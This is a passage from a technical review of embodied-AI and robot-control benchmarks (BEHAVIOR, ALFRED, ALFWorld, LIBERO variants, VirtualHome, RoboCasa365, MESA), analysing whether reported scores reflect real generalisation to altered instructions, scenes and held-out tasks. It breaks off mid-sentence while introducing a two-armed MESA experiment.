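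Performance can be fragile even on a familiar task. For example, the q-score for cooking bacon fell from 75.7% to zero. In 7 of the 10 public test episodes, the bacon tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm below its height in all 199 training demonstrations. Larchenko and colleagues think this probably contributed to the drop, although the model also scored zero in the other three episodes.

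For 14 tasks that the learned model did poorly on, the team handed control to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. The agent measures positions from the camera images and writes short programs that move the robot. Its average q-score on those tasks was 63.9%, compared with 10.8% for the learned model. The team had picked tasks where the agent did better in trials or where the learned model scored about zero, so the gap would probably be smaller across all 100 tasks.

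Unlike the learned model, this agent uses a general model that can read an instruction for a task nobody has listed. But before it attempted each of the 14 tasks, the team gave it the goal definition and human demonstrations, and let it practise in training episodes where it could save its progress, retry difficult steps and check which goal conditions held. It then wrote notes for later copies of itself. When the team moved practice sessions to unfamiliar arrangements, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded. These results are good evidence that a general model can learn a chore by practising, but they don't show how it would do on a chore it had never practised.

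He and colleagues describe a similar agent from SenseNova and colleagues, which also uses GPT-6 Astra and draws on knowledge prepared from the demonstrations. It attempted one episode of each of the 100 tasks and succeeded in 37%. Preparation and execution together averaged more than 400 minutes per task.

### Does a fixed list make the test too easy?

These results may mean that a fixed task list rewards systems that can't accept a new task. The gains from specialising support this. IF1001 gained 6 points of q-score from its task groups, and the shared model in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* trailed the specialised policies by 12 points. A team that had to prepare for unknown tasks couldn't have used either method in the same way, and would have scored lower than teams that specialised.

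On the other reading, knowing the list was not enough, because the 2025 winner completed only 12.4% of the episodes. Its failures were mostly physical, and clumsy picking up and releasing accounted for about a third of those the team labelled. The team later compared results on ten tasks from 2025 and 2026. Full success rose from 20% to 36%, and failures caused by doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half, but the number caused by clumsiness, such as dropping or missing objects, hardly changed.

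IF1001's results suggest that unreliability was a large part of the problem. Its system fully completed 40.9% of the public episodes on average, but 79.5% when the team took the best result for each episode from all its past evaluations. Picking the best of many attempts always inflates a score, and these attempts came from different versions of the system. Still, for most episodes, at least one version had succeeded.

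These readings are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. New object positions were a serious test for control policies in 2025, and they still are for the bacon task. But a low score doesn't make a narrow test broad. A robot's failure to grip a tray doesn't show whether it could learn to iron a shirt from a written request. The argument from difficulty also gets weaker as scores rise. The winner's full-success rate rose from 12.4% to 48.2% in a year, and even at 95%, the contest would have tested only known tasks in new arrangements.

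### What can be inferred from a winning design

A single system can prove that an ability isn't necessary for a given score. Robot Learning Collective won the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest with a model that can't process text, so winning didn't require understanding language. Similarly, FILM led ALFRED in 2021 with seven fixed plans. Neither result proves that the same design could reach a perfect score. The task ID in BEHAVIOR already identifies the goal completely, but text could still help a model use what it learned before the contest, for example that bacon is usually in the fridge.

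This reasoning doesn't apply to other systems. Comet and FILM both operated on a fixed list, but Comet takes free text and may have kept some of π0.5's ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. The GPT-6 Astra agent would very likely make a reasonable attempt at many unlisted chores. If systems can ignore language on a benchmark, their scores don't measure how well they understand it, so two systems with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do elsewhere.

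Even the model without text had learned something more general than a set of 50 or 100 separate routines. Larchenko and colleagues found that models trained on a single task never tried to recover from a mistake, while the model trained on many tasks did, although no demonstration showed a recovery. In one 2026 episode, the robot dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. In another, it put the rubbish bin down too early, then dropped a can into it and skipped the usual step of picking the bin up again. The model can apparently use parts of what it learned in situations that nobody demonstrated, but testing it on a new chore would first require training a code for that chore.

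## What happens when instructions and scenes are altered

FILM's code shows that it can't wipe a table, but most newer systems are large trained models, and reading their code reveals little about how they choose actions. Researchers test these systems by changing one thing, such as the wording of the instruction or the position of an object, and keeping the rest of the chore the same.

A drop in the score has at least three possible explanations. Suppose an agent can put a hot potato slice on the counter, but fails once somebody moves the potato to the windowsill. It may have memorised a routine that starts by the sink. It may be looking for the potato but fail to recognise it in bright light. Or the windowsill may be awkward to reach, so that any agent would do worse. Each explanation needs its own control:

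| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats a memorised routine | Ask for something else in the same scene and see whether it still does the old chore |
| Its perception is fragile | Give it the true positions of the objects instead of making it find them |
| The test became harder | Let people, or a very different system, attempt the altered episodes |

An unchanged score can also indicate a problem. If an agent still fetches the potato after someone deletes the instruction, it wasn't using the instruction.

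### Taking away the instruction or the images

In unseen rooms, the first ALFRED model that Shridhar and colleagues built met hardly more goal conditions than versions without instructions or without images. This is weak evidence that either input is useless, because the full model completed only about 8 of 1,529 tasks and its performance had little room to fall. In familiar rooms, the best model completed 4.0% of tasks, while the version without instructions completed 0.2% and the one without images completed none.

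Testing one step at a time is more informative, because the model was good at some of the steps. These are its scores in unseen rooms when it took over partway through a demonstration:

| Step | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 88% | 86% |
| Cool | 94% | 75% |
| Put down | 51% | 31% |
| Pick up | 20% | 9% |
| Switch on | 54% | 4% |

Heating hardly depends on the instruction, because a microwave works the same way whatever the agent is holding, whereas switching something on depends on it almost completely. Without images, the model scored below 2% on every kind of step, so it needed vision even though the whole-task results seemed to show otherwise.

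Control policies for robot arms now succeed often enough for whole-task experiments to work. Much of this research uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop chores such as putting salad dressing in a basket. Its standard test has 40 tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *LIBERO-PRO* that these are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice.

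In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several policies an empty instruction. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, normally succeeds in 97% of LIBERO episodes. Without an instruction, it did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the object to be moved, and much worse only on the longest tasks. When the researchers replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. Zhou and colleagues also saw a robot ignore its instruction. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket.

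If a policy's score doesn't fall when the instruction is changed, neither fragile perception nor a harder test can explain the result. The policy must be working out the task from the scene. This is a reasonable thing for it to learn, because LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026, *RageVLA*). If a particular arrangement of bottles always appears with the "salad dressing" task, the policy can identify the task without reading the instruction.

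Language-model agents also often keep acting when the task description is removed, though less consistently. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" at 150 points midway through ALFWorld episodes. The prompt let the model either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81% of its responses, and four other models acted in 73% to 99%.

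Acting without a task can be reasonable, since opening a drawer to see what's inside could help with many chores. But the models acted most readily when the recent history suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf. GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time in those cases and 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash usually noted that the task was missing, then did something that made sense only for a particular goal.

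### Rewording the instruction

Shridhar and colleagues tested their ALFWorld agent on goals written by people, which contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns the agent had never encountered, including "chill" and "rag". In unseen rooms in the visual simulator, these goals reduced the success rate of the agent trained on all six templates from 10% to 3%, or from about 13 successful episodes to 4.

The all-template agent may have lost many episodes by misreading which kind of chore the person wanted. Agents trained on a single template can't make this mistake, and their success stayed at 22% on cleaning tasks and fell only from 19% to 17% on cooling tasks. An agent that has only ever cooled things doesn't need to understand "chill"; it only has to identify the object and the destination. However, single-template success fell from 16% to 5% on heating tasks and from 24% to 10% on Pick & Place, so unfamiliar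 nouns probably mattered as well. With so few episodes per template, these differences are rough.

Apart from vocabulary, the test also became harder because people sometimes leave out details, like the worker who wrote "Clean a red cloth" without saying where to put it. People who tried ALFRED's tasks nearly always succeeded, but they had the step-by-step instructions too. To find out how much of the drop was due to the agent, someone would have to test people on the goal sentence alone.

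Newer control policies seem much less sensitive to wording. On LIBERO-Plus, rewriting the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 81.5%, a smaller drop than most other changes caused. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policy understands language well, it picks out keywords, or it mostly ignores the instruction. Some rewrites replaced the keywords with descriptions and still had little effect, which counts against keyword matching. The experiment with empty instructions suggests that the policy mostly ignores the instruction rather than understanding it well.

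Instructions evidently do influence OpenVLA-OFT's movements, even though it can often succeed without them. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with four kinds of altered instruction. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its normal success rate with paraphrases, typing errors and vague wording, but only 0.4% when the instruction also contained distracting content. Most of the other policies kept more than 60% of theirs with the same distractions, so the altered instructions were still usable.

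### Asking for something else in the same scene

Changing the goal tests for memorised routines better than removing it, because an agent that repeats the old routine now fails. In 2022, Akula and colleagues built ALFRED-L, a test set that changes ALFRED's instructions so that the agent has to depart from the usual sequence of objects. Models trained on ALFRED tended to follow the usual sequence anyway. Models trained on additional, modified demonstrations adapted better, which suggests that the new instructions could be followed.

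Fei and colleagues ran a similar test with LIBERO. They changed an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup so that it asked for the tomato sauce, which was already on the table. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often picked up the soup. Its success at the original task shows that it could see and grasp objects in that scene. Poor vision might make it pick up the wrong tin occasionally, but wouldn't explain why it so often chose the one from training.

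Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this experiment in text, where the agent reads a description of the room and perception plays no part. They stopped an ALFWorld episode partway through, kept the whole history, and replaced the task with one for which the next recorded action would be wrong. They ran the simulator to confirm that the new task was still achievable from that point.

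As the models trained on more demonstrations, they generally became more likely to repeat the recorded action. One model, Qwen3-8B, was holding a phone next to a drawer when its task was changed to putting two phones in the safe. It restated the new task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer. This is good evidence that training on demonstrations can teach an agent to continue a familiar sequence instead of pursuing the goal. The agent might still complete the episode, since it could take the phone out again. A training penalty reduced the problem by applying when a model assigns the recorded action nearly as high a probability under a different task.

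Zhou and colleagues include changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO. π0.5, the control policy that the leading teams in the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest built on, succeeds in well over 90% of standard LIBERO episodes but in only about 1% when the task changes. However, Singh and Kanjilal found that the 1% figure depends on which instruction the policy receives. In an independent evaluation that used the altered task's instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 26% of episodes. That is still a steep drop, but a policy that succeeds in a quarter of episodes can't be replaying its old movements every time.

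This also affects comparisons with newer systems. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in words before each movement, by trial and error on LIBERO rather than from demonstrations. It succeeded in 57.4% of episodes with a changed task, which they compare with 0.75% for π0.5, a figure from Zhou and colleagues. Measured against 26% instead, the improvement is about twofold. Their model's success rate also fell less when the task changed, since it was only 74.4% on standard LIBERO, well below π0.5's.

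### Changing the worked examples in a prompt

Each of ReAct's ALFWorld prompts includes two worked examples from the episode's template. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, changed the examples and measured success again:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the same template | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
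| One from the same template, one from another | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Two from another template | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| One from each of the six templates | 32.0% | Prompt too long | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Two from the same template, with objects and places renamed | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

All four models nearly always failed when both examples came from another template. They may have been copying the examples, or the test may have become harder, because the examples also show which commands exist. A model given only examples of moving objects may fail because it has not been shown commands such as "heat potato 1 with microwave 1".

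Two more experiments help separate these explanations. In one, the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there. The examples contained every necessary command, yet GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the examples showed heating and the task was to put an object somewhere, which is part of any heating task. Success fell from 18% to zero. Missing commands can't account for much of either drop, so copying is the better explanation for this model.

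Bhambri and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning in the examples with an empty phrase, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better. They conclude that the similarity between the examples and the task matters far more than the reasoning. This seems right for those two models, but Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30% with the empty phrase, so the reasoning probably helped it. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 60 episodes each, which makes smaller differences in their results unreliable.

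These models are old, and the best models that Cui and colleagues tested in early 2025 did well without any examples. Dependence on matching examples was therefore a weakness of particular models, and we can't tell from a score obtained with such examples whether a given model still has it.

### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues found that robots trained on LIBERO often reached for the place where an object used to be. For OpenVLA and π0, two widely used policies, success fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance. Because the robot might have misjudged the object's position, the researchers also tried removing the target object, salad dressing, altogether. The policy still closed the gripper on the empty spot, which suggests that it had memorised the movement.

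Fei and colleagues separated two changes that benchmarks often combine under "layout". Adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to several policies, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success.

Singh and Kanjilal tried to build a policy that wouldn't depend on fixed positions. They generated about 130,000 demonstrations with the objects and furniture in random places, and added a detector that gives the policy a list of objects with their coordinates. The resulting system, RageVLA, averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task episodes, while six earlier policies averaged between 0% and 11%. (The low figures are partly due to the problem with instructions described above.)

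In their most useful experiment, the researchers tested how RageVLA succeeds at putting groceries in a basket by shuffling the coordinates in the list it receives and leaving the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, although every object was in its usual place. Shuffling would not have affected a policy that replayed memorised paths, so RageVLA must act on the positions it receives. When the researchers moved the target object by 28 cm and gave RageVLA correct coordinates, it succeeded in 86.5% of episodes.

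Altered episodes can also be harder than the originals. Singh and Kanjilal note that the official LIBERO-PRO test doesn't filter out starting arrangements in which objects collide. But most of the moved-object tasks are clearly possible. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes and debugs a robot program for each task, succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes on each of the ten grocery tasks with moved objects. Debugging a separate program for each task gives ASPIRE an advantage over a single policy, but its results still show that the low scores of other policies on those tasks came mainly from the policies.

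An average over all kinds of alteration hides how heavily success depends on what changed. OpenVLA's overall LIBERO-PRO score is 52%, although it solves none of the episodes with moved objects or changed tasks. Its successes come from episodes where the colours or the wording change and the old movements still work. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) shows the same pattern, with 93% on reworded instructions, 72% on restyled objects, 21% on changed tasks and 18% on moved objects. Its average is 51%, close to π0.5's 53%.

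The same problem appears on LIBERO-Plus, though at higher success rates. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 87.8% of episodes overall, one of the best results so far, but in only 58.4% of those with a changed layout.

### Changing what the robot sees

Some alterations change only the robot's camera view or starting pose, leaving the objects and the goal the same. On LIBERO-Plus, moving the main camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the arm's starting pose cut it to 6.6%. The model may have memorised a path that begins from one exact pose, but it can't have failed because it forgot how to do the chore, since the chore is the same.

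Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes, and its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new camera views therefore contained enough information to do the chores, and the earlier failures occurred because the views were unfamiliar.

Comparing two overall scores is a weaker method. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) reports that one policy scored 98.05% on LIBERO and 85.15% on LIBERO-Plus, with the largest gap on the longest tasks. It warns that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one alteration or to task length.

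Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing every altered episode with an unaltered one that has the same task, starting arrangement and success check. Each of their 22 alterations comes in three strengths. The seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of the unaltered episodes and 40% to 63% of the altered ones. The ranking also changed, with AVA-VLA one point ahead of CogACT in unaltered episodes and almost nine points behind in altered ones.

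Testing several policies on the same altered images also helps show whether the images are still usable. With strong motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate, but TBD-VLA kept about 68%. The blurred images must still show enough to do many of the tasks, so π0.5's failure reflects fragile perception. Blocking part of the camera's view gave a less clear result. All seven policies lost more than half of their normal success, and the experiment had no human participants, so some of those episodes may have been too hard for anyone.

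## What happens when whole tasks are held out of training

ALFRED and ALFWorld test agents on the same kinds of chore they trained on. A more direct way to find out whether an agent can do other chores is to hold some out of training. For example, researchers could remove every washing task from the training data, then ask the agent to wash a plate.

A lower score on the held-out chores doesn't by itself show that an agent generalises poorly, because those chores, like altered episodes, might be harder. Researchers can check this by comparing scores on the two groups of chores for an agent trained on neither group, or for one trained equally on both. Several recent studies allow one of these comparisons.

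### Planning agents and new task types

The VirtualHome test in *TESS* has 25 goal templates, such as cleaning an object, putting one object on another, or putting something in an appliance and switching it on. The researchers fill the templates' slots from about 300 object categories, place each task in one of 50 apartments, and run a hand-written program to confirm that the task is possible. GPT-4.1 then turns the goal into a natural request. The agents work in text, with 13 high-level actions.

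The training set has 3,000 tasks. The 1,000 test tasks take place in other apartments and fall into three groups: those whose templates and objects both appear in the training set, those with new templates, and those with new objects. Of the ten agents tested, seven rely on OpenAI models that were not trained on the benchmark, and three rely mainly on small open models trained on the 3,000 tasks.

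| Agent | Trained on the benchmark? | Familiar tasks | New task types | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT+ZSP | No | 75.5% | 73.4% | 46.0% |
| FLTRNN | No | 71.9% | 75.0% | 47.8% |
| Tree-Planner | No | 64.5% | 70.3% | 37.9% |
| Reflexion | No | 59.0% | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| ReAct | No | 55.2% | 53.7% | 21.7% |
| ProgPrompt | No | 49.9% | 50.9% | 24.2% |
| TESS-GPT | No | 85.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% |
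| LID | Yes | 74.2% | 53.4% | 48.4% |
| Equilibrium Planner | Yes | 69.1% | 59.4% | 45.3% |
| TESS-Qwen | Yes | 87.2% | 70.3% | 72.0% |

LID and ReAct are the most useful pair to compare, because both see only part of the apartment and choose one action at a time. LID learns by copying expert demonstrations. Shuang Li and colleagues introduced it in 2022 using GPT-2, but the version in this test uses Qwen3-8B, a much newer model. On new task types, the two agents lose:

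LID: 74.2 − 53.4 = 20.8 points
ReAct: 55.2 − 53.7 = 1.5 points

ReAct lost only 1.5 points on the new task types, so they are probably not much harder in themselves. Training gave LID a 19-point lead over ReAct on familiar templates but no lead on new ones, which suggests that LID depends on the templates it was trained on.

New objects give a very different result. LID lost 25.8 points on them, which looks even worse than its loss on new task types, but ReAct lost 33.5 points without having trained on any of the objects. Those tasks are simply harder, and the researchers explain why. A task goes into the new-object group if any of its target objects is new, and a task with many objects is more likely to include one. If a share p of objects is new and a task involves n of them, the chance that it lands in the group is:

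1 − (1 − p)^n

If each object has a 10% chance of being held out (an assumed value for p), a task with one object has a 10% chance of landing in the held-out group, and a task with six objects has a 47% chance. Holding out objects this way therefore also tends to select longer tasks, so LID's lower score on that group is not evidence that it struggles with unfamiliar objects.

The other untrained agents support both conclusions. The six besides TESS-GPT scored an average of 2 points higher on new task types than on familiar ones, and 27 points lower on new objects. Two of the six had extra help, because Reflexion can restart up to five times after a failure and Tree-Planner gets credit for the best of 50 plans. But that help was available in all three groups, so it doesn't explain why scores didn't fall on new task types in particular.

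### How far to trust the comparison

The untrained agents did see some worked examples in their prompts. Researchers wrote five by hand for each of ReAct, CoT+ZSP and ProgPrompt, and five for each of FLTRNN's two stages. The paper doesn't specify which templates the examples show. If some show the held-out templates, the untrained agents had an advantage over LID on those templates. The advantage would be small, because five examples cover at most a fifth of the 25 templates if each shows one, and every task comes with the same five.

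Model size is a more serious problem. ReAct uses a GPT-4.1 model and LID uses a model with 8 billion parameters, and a small model might find the new task types harder for reasons unrelated to its training. Testing Qwen3-8B with ReAct's prompt and no fine-tuning would show whether it does, and whether LID's training helped at all on new task types. LID scored about as well as a much larger model on those types, so it may have learned something general from its 3,000 tasks.

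Chance also affects the figures. If the 1,000 test tasks keep the proportions of the full dataset, each new group has about 220 tasks, and a change between groups has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. LID's loss is well outside that margin, while ReAct's loss and the other untrained agents' gains are within it. The choice of held-out templates adds uncertainty because there were only 25 to draw from.

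TESS-GPT and TESS-Qwen are closer in design than LID and ReAct. Both turn the request into predicates, explore until they find the objects they need, then search for a sequence of actions that makes the predicates true. Both predict the effects of each action using rules written by GPT-4.1. TESS-GPT uses GPT models for the remaining steps, while TESS-Qwen uses fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. On new task types, TESS-GPT lost 10.4 points and TESS-Qwen lost 16.9, so by this comparison training accounts for only about 6.5 points of TESS-Qwen's loss.

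Part of that loss comes from misreading the goal. TESS-Qwen translated 89.1% of requests into the correct predicates, while TESS-GPT translated 96.0%, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to new task types. When they supplied the correct predicates, TESS-Qwen's overall success rate rose from 80.2% to 84.8%. Equilibrium Planner, which repeatedly revises its own plan, also lost less than LID, at 9.7 points. All three trained agents did worse on new task types, but LID's loss of 20.8 points was the largest and shouldn't be taken as typical of fine-tuning.

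### New tasks in new scenes

Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, held out tasks and scenes together in three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks in training | New tasks | Scenes in training | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | 16 instructions | 62 instructions | 10 | 10 |
| ALFWorld | 4 templates | 2 templates | 3 categories | 1 category |
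| RLBench, adapted to text commands | 3 task categories | 1 task category | 4 categories | 2 categories |

They compared several agents based on small Llama models. Three of them make the pattern clear. The first gets only a prompt, the second also gets relevant examples from the training data in its prompt, and the third has fine-tuned on that data. Each cell gives success in familiar settings, then in new ones:

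| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld | RLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (ZSP) | 10.8% → 7.3% | 2.3% → 2.1% | 11.3% → 10.4% |
| Prompt with examples (LLM-Planner) | 51.0% → 36.1% | 11.7% → 8.5% | 35.2% → 19.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.4% → 44.2% | 51.8% → 39.6% | 65.5% → 15.6% |

The fine-tuned agent lost 17, 12 and 50 points, while the prompt-only agent barely changed. This result is hard to read in the same way as LID and ReAct because the prompt-only agent, which failed nearly everything from the start, is a poor control. An agent that succeeds in 2.3% of familiar episodes can't lose 12 points, however hard the new ones are.

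LLM-Planner is more informative because its performance fell even though its model was not fine-tuned. It lost almost as much as the fine-tuned agent in VirtualHome, and it lost 15 points in RLBench. The examples in its prompt come from the training data, so they presumably fit new tasks less well. An agent can therefore depend on the training tasks through its prompt as well as its weights, much as the older models tested by Bhambri and colleagues depended on matching examples.

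RLBench has the most striking drop, 50 points, although its new tasks sound very similar to the old ones. The agents trained on placing, pouring and cleaning, with tasks such as putting a knife on a chopping board. The held-out tasks involve putting things into other things, such as a carrot into a frying pan, and the available commands are the same. But the new tasks also come with new scenes, which could account for much of the drop. The published averages don't separate the effect of the scenes from that of the tasks.

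The "unseen" VirtualHome tasks may also be less new than they sound. Jang and colleagues describe 78 instructions across four task categories, and 16 of those instructions appear in training. Many of the other 62 therefore probably involve a familiar kind of chore with different objects, which is a weaker test than a held-out template would be.

TMoW, the method Jang and colleagues propose, does much better in new settings. It trains a separate small add-on to the language model for each combination of task and scene, then blends the three that best match the current situation. In VirtualHome, its success rate fell only from 83.6% to 80.7% in new settings. When it used one add-on at a time, its success rate in new settings was 65.4%. The gain from blending suggests that many new tasks share pieces with several old ones, and that an agent can handle them if it finds the right pieces.

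Five demonstrations from each new VirtualHome setting also recovered more than half of the 17 percentage points the fine-tuned agent had lost. Its success rate rose from 44.2% to 50.5% after one demonstration per setting, and to 54.4% after five.

### Control policies and untrained combinations

RoboCasa365 requires the robot to control its own movements, whereas the simulator carried out each action in the experiments described so far. It tests whether a robot that has learned to open a drawer and pick up a cup can do a chore that requires both. Its tasks draw on eight kinds of skill, including picking and placing, turning knobs, pressing buttons and driving around the kitchen.

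Nasiriany and colleagues trained four control policies on 300 tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each. They then tested the policies on 18 single-skill tasks, 16 multi-skill tasks from the 300, and 16 multi-skill tasks held out of training. The held-out tasks come from a different set of activities but take place in kitchens used in training.

Later systems score far higher on the same three groups. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedRSI*, compare several of them, and the last five rows come from their results:

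| System | Single skills | Trained combinations | Untrained combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 15.7% | 0.2% | 1.25% |
| π0 | 36.3% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.0% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| RLDX-1 | 60.0% | 21.3% | 5.0% |
| WorldDreamer | 66.3% | 26.7% | 9.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |
| Harness VLA | 91.3% | 55.8% | 40.1% |
| EmbodiedRSI | 94.4% | 63.1% | 71.3% |

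(For π0, Song and colleagues list slightly different figures: 34.6%, 6.1% and 1.1%.)

RoboCasa365 has no untrained agent like ReAct to check whether the untrained combinations are harder, but another of its experiments serves the purpose. Nasiriany and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 directly on demonstrations of the test tasks, without the 300-task training beforehand. Both groups of combinations were then equally familiar:

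| Demonstrations per task | Combinations from the 300 tasks | Combinations outside them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| 150 | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| 500 | 35.0% | 33.3% |

The two groups are about equally hard when training is equal. After training on the 300 tasks, GR00T N1.5 scored 9.6% on the combinations included in that training and 4.4% on the others, so the gap likely comes from training on the first group.

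Compounding failures at single skills may explain most of the low scores on trained combinations. If a robot succeeds at a single skill 43% of the time and each attempt is independent, it completes a chain of two skills 0.43² = 18% of the time and a chain of three 8% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since the chains tested range from two steps to fifteen and some skills are easier than others. Still, GR00T N1.5's 9.6% on trained combinations is about what we'd expect from a robot that has no trouble combining skills but often fails at individual ones.

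The size of the loss also depends on how we measure it. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 kept 56% of its success on trained combinations when tested on untrained ones, and π0 kept 13%. In points, however, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 lost more, 25 against 4.5. The share kept is the more sensible measure here, because π0 had only 5.2 points to lose. Neither measure is useful for Diffusion Policy, which scored close to zero on both groups and slightly higher on the untrained one, presumably by luck.

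By the relative measure, the stronger systems have generally improved faster on untrained combinations than on trained ones. Better single skills explain only part of this, because they raise the score on every chain and should raise both groups alike. Something else must have improved as well, perhaps the ability to follow instructions for an unfamiliar sequence. The table can't show what it was, because the systems differ in their training data and design.

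### Practising a held-out task

EmbodiedRSI scored 71.3% on untrained combinations, compared with 40.1% for Harness VLA, the next best system. Both use the same robot model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, without changing it. They differ in the harness, the software around the model that decides when to call it, what to ask of it, and what to do after a failure.

EmbodiedRSI improves its harness by running a task with and without a proposed change, such as new code or a new skill, from the same starting state. It chooses its next experiment by dividing the uncertainty the result should remove by the time and computing the experiment will take. It also tests code and skills together, because a change to one may only help alongside a change to the other. On untrained combinations, changing both gave 71.3%, compared with 55.6% for changing skills alone.

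The robot model never trained on these combinations, but the harness seems to have practised them. Song and colleagues use different random starting conditions for practice and testing, but their settings allow up to 200 practice episodes per task run. If so, 71.3% measures how well a system performs an untrained combination after many attempts at it, rather than the first time it is asked. In one of their LIBERO-PRO experiments, on chores with altered instructions, the system improved with practice, and its success rate over the latest eight attempts settled at 100% only around episode 48.

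The score is also higher than EmbodiedRSI's 63.1% on trained combinations, which is odd if the two groups are about equally hard. Song and colleagues attribute the gain over other systems to the harness's ability to reorganise familiar behaviours for a new task. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same harness raised the robot model's score by 39 points on untrained combinations and only 6 on trained ones. Whatever the cause, when a system does better on "unseen" tasks than on "seen" ones, its scores no longer show the effect the split was meant to measure.

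The ability to learn a task through repeated attempts in the harness is still valuable. A household robot that needed 50 attempts to learn a new chore could be useful if the attempts were easy to run and harmless, as they are in simulation. In a real home, failed attempts at a chore such as carrying soup could cause spills or burns.

Retraining the robot model is the more traditional way to add a chore. In kitchens it hadn't trained in, GR00T N1.5 completed 0.2% of the untrained combinations after its general training, which in this experiment also included generated demonstrations of single skills. It completed 22.7% after 50 demonstrations of each combination and 42.1% after 500. It completed 40.6% of the combinations from its original training after 500 new demonstrations of each, so with that much practice, the held-out tasks were evidently no longer at a disadvantage.

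However, each round of training can reduce a robot's success on tasks it learned earlier. In another experiment, Nasiriany and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 in four phases, starting with single skills and moving on to increasingly long chores, without retraining on earlier data. Success on single skills fell from 41.5% after the first phase to 10.6% after the last. Success on chores with two or three stages fell from 24.5% to 1.7%. On the longest chores, which the robot had just practised, success reached 4.3%. Testing only the newly added tasks can therefore miss a large loss on old ones.

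### New combinations and new objects in MESA

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a tabletop benchmark that tests several kinds of novelty separately. The one-armed version has 70 training tasks with 100 demonstrations each, such as putting an apple on a tray or putting garlic in a drawer and closing it. The two-armed version has 57 training tasks. Every scene contains other objects and places to put them, so a robot can't work out its task by looking at the table, as it often can in LIBERO.

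One of MESA's test sets combines practised steps in new ways. Some tasks have a familiar structure with a new pairing of objects, while others have a new, longer structure, such as two pick-and-place tasks in a row. Another test set uses kinds of object that never appeared in training.

The benchmark also records whether a robot that failed its task completed a different one. Wilcox and colleagues use this to calculate a language-following rate:

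L = S/(S + D)

S is the share of episodes in which the robot did the right task and D is the share in which it did a wrong one. They report S and L, which is enough to work out D. For π0.5, the best policy they tested, the one-armed results come out roughly as follows:

| Test set | Right task | Wrong task | No task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 62.8% | 8.9% | 28.3% |
| New combinations | 46.7% | 10.6% | 42.7% |
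| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 33.5% | 40.1% |

On new combinations, π0.5 rarely did the wrong task but mostly failed to finish any, partly because of task length. A robot that completes one task 63% of the time would complete two in a row about 39% of the time, even if it had no trouble combining them. The 46.7% average covers both the longer tasks and those with a familiar structure, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each group.

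On new kinds of object, π0.5 did the wrong task more often than the right one. It could still grasp and place objects, but often chose the wrong one. Even on objects it had trained with, its typical mistakes were understandable ones, such as picking up an apple when told to pick up a tomato.

For the two-armed robot, Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model that had no training on the benchmark. It receives the instruction, three camera images and the positions of the arms, and replies with where each hand should go next. It can therefore play the part that ReAct plays in the VirtualHome test:

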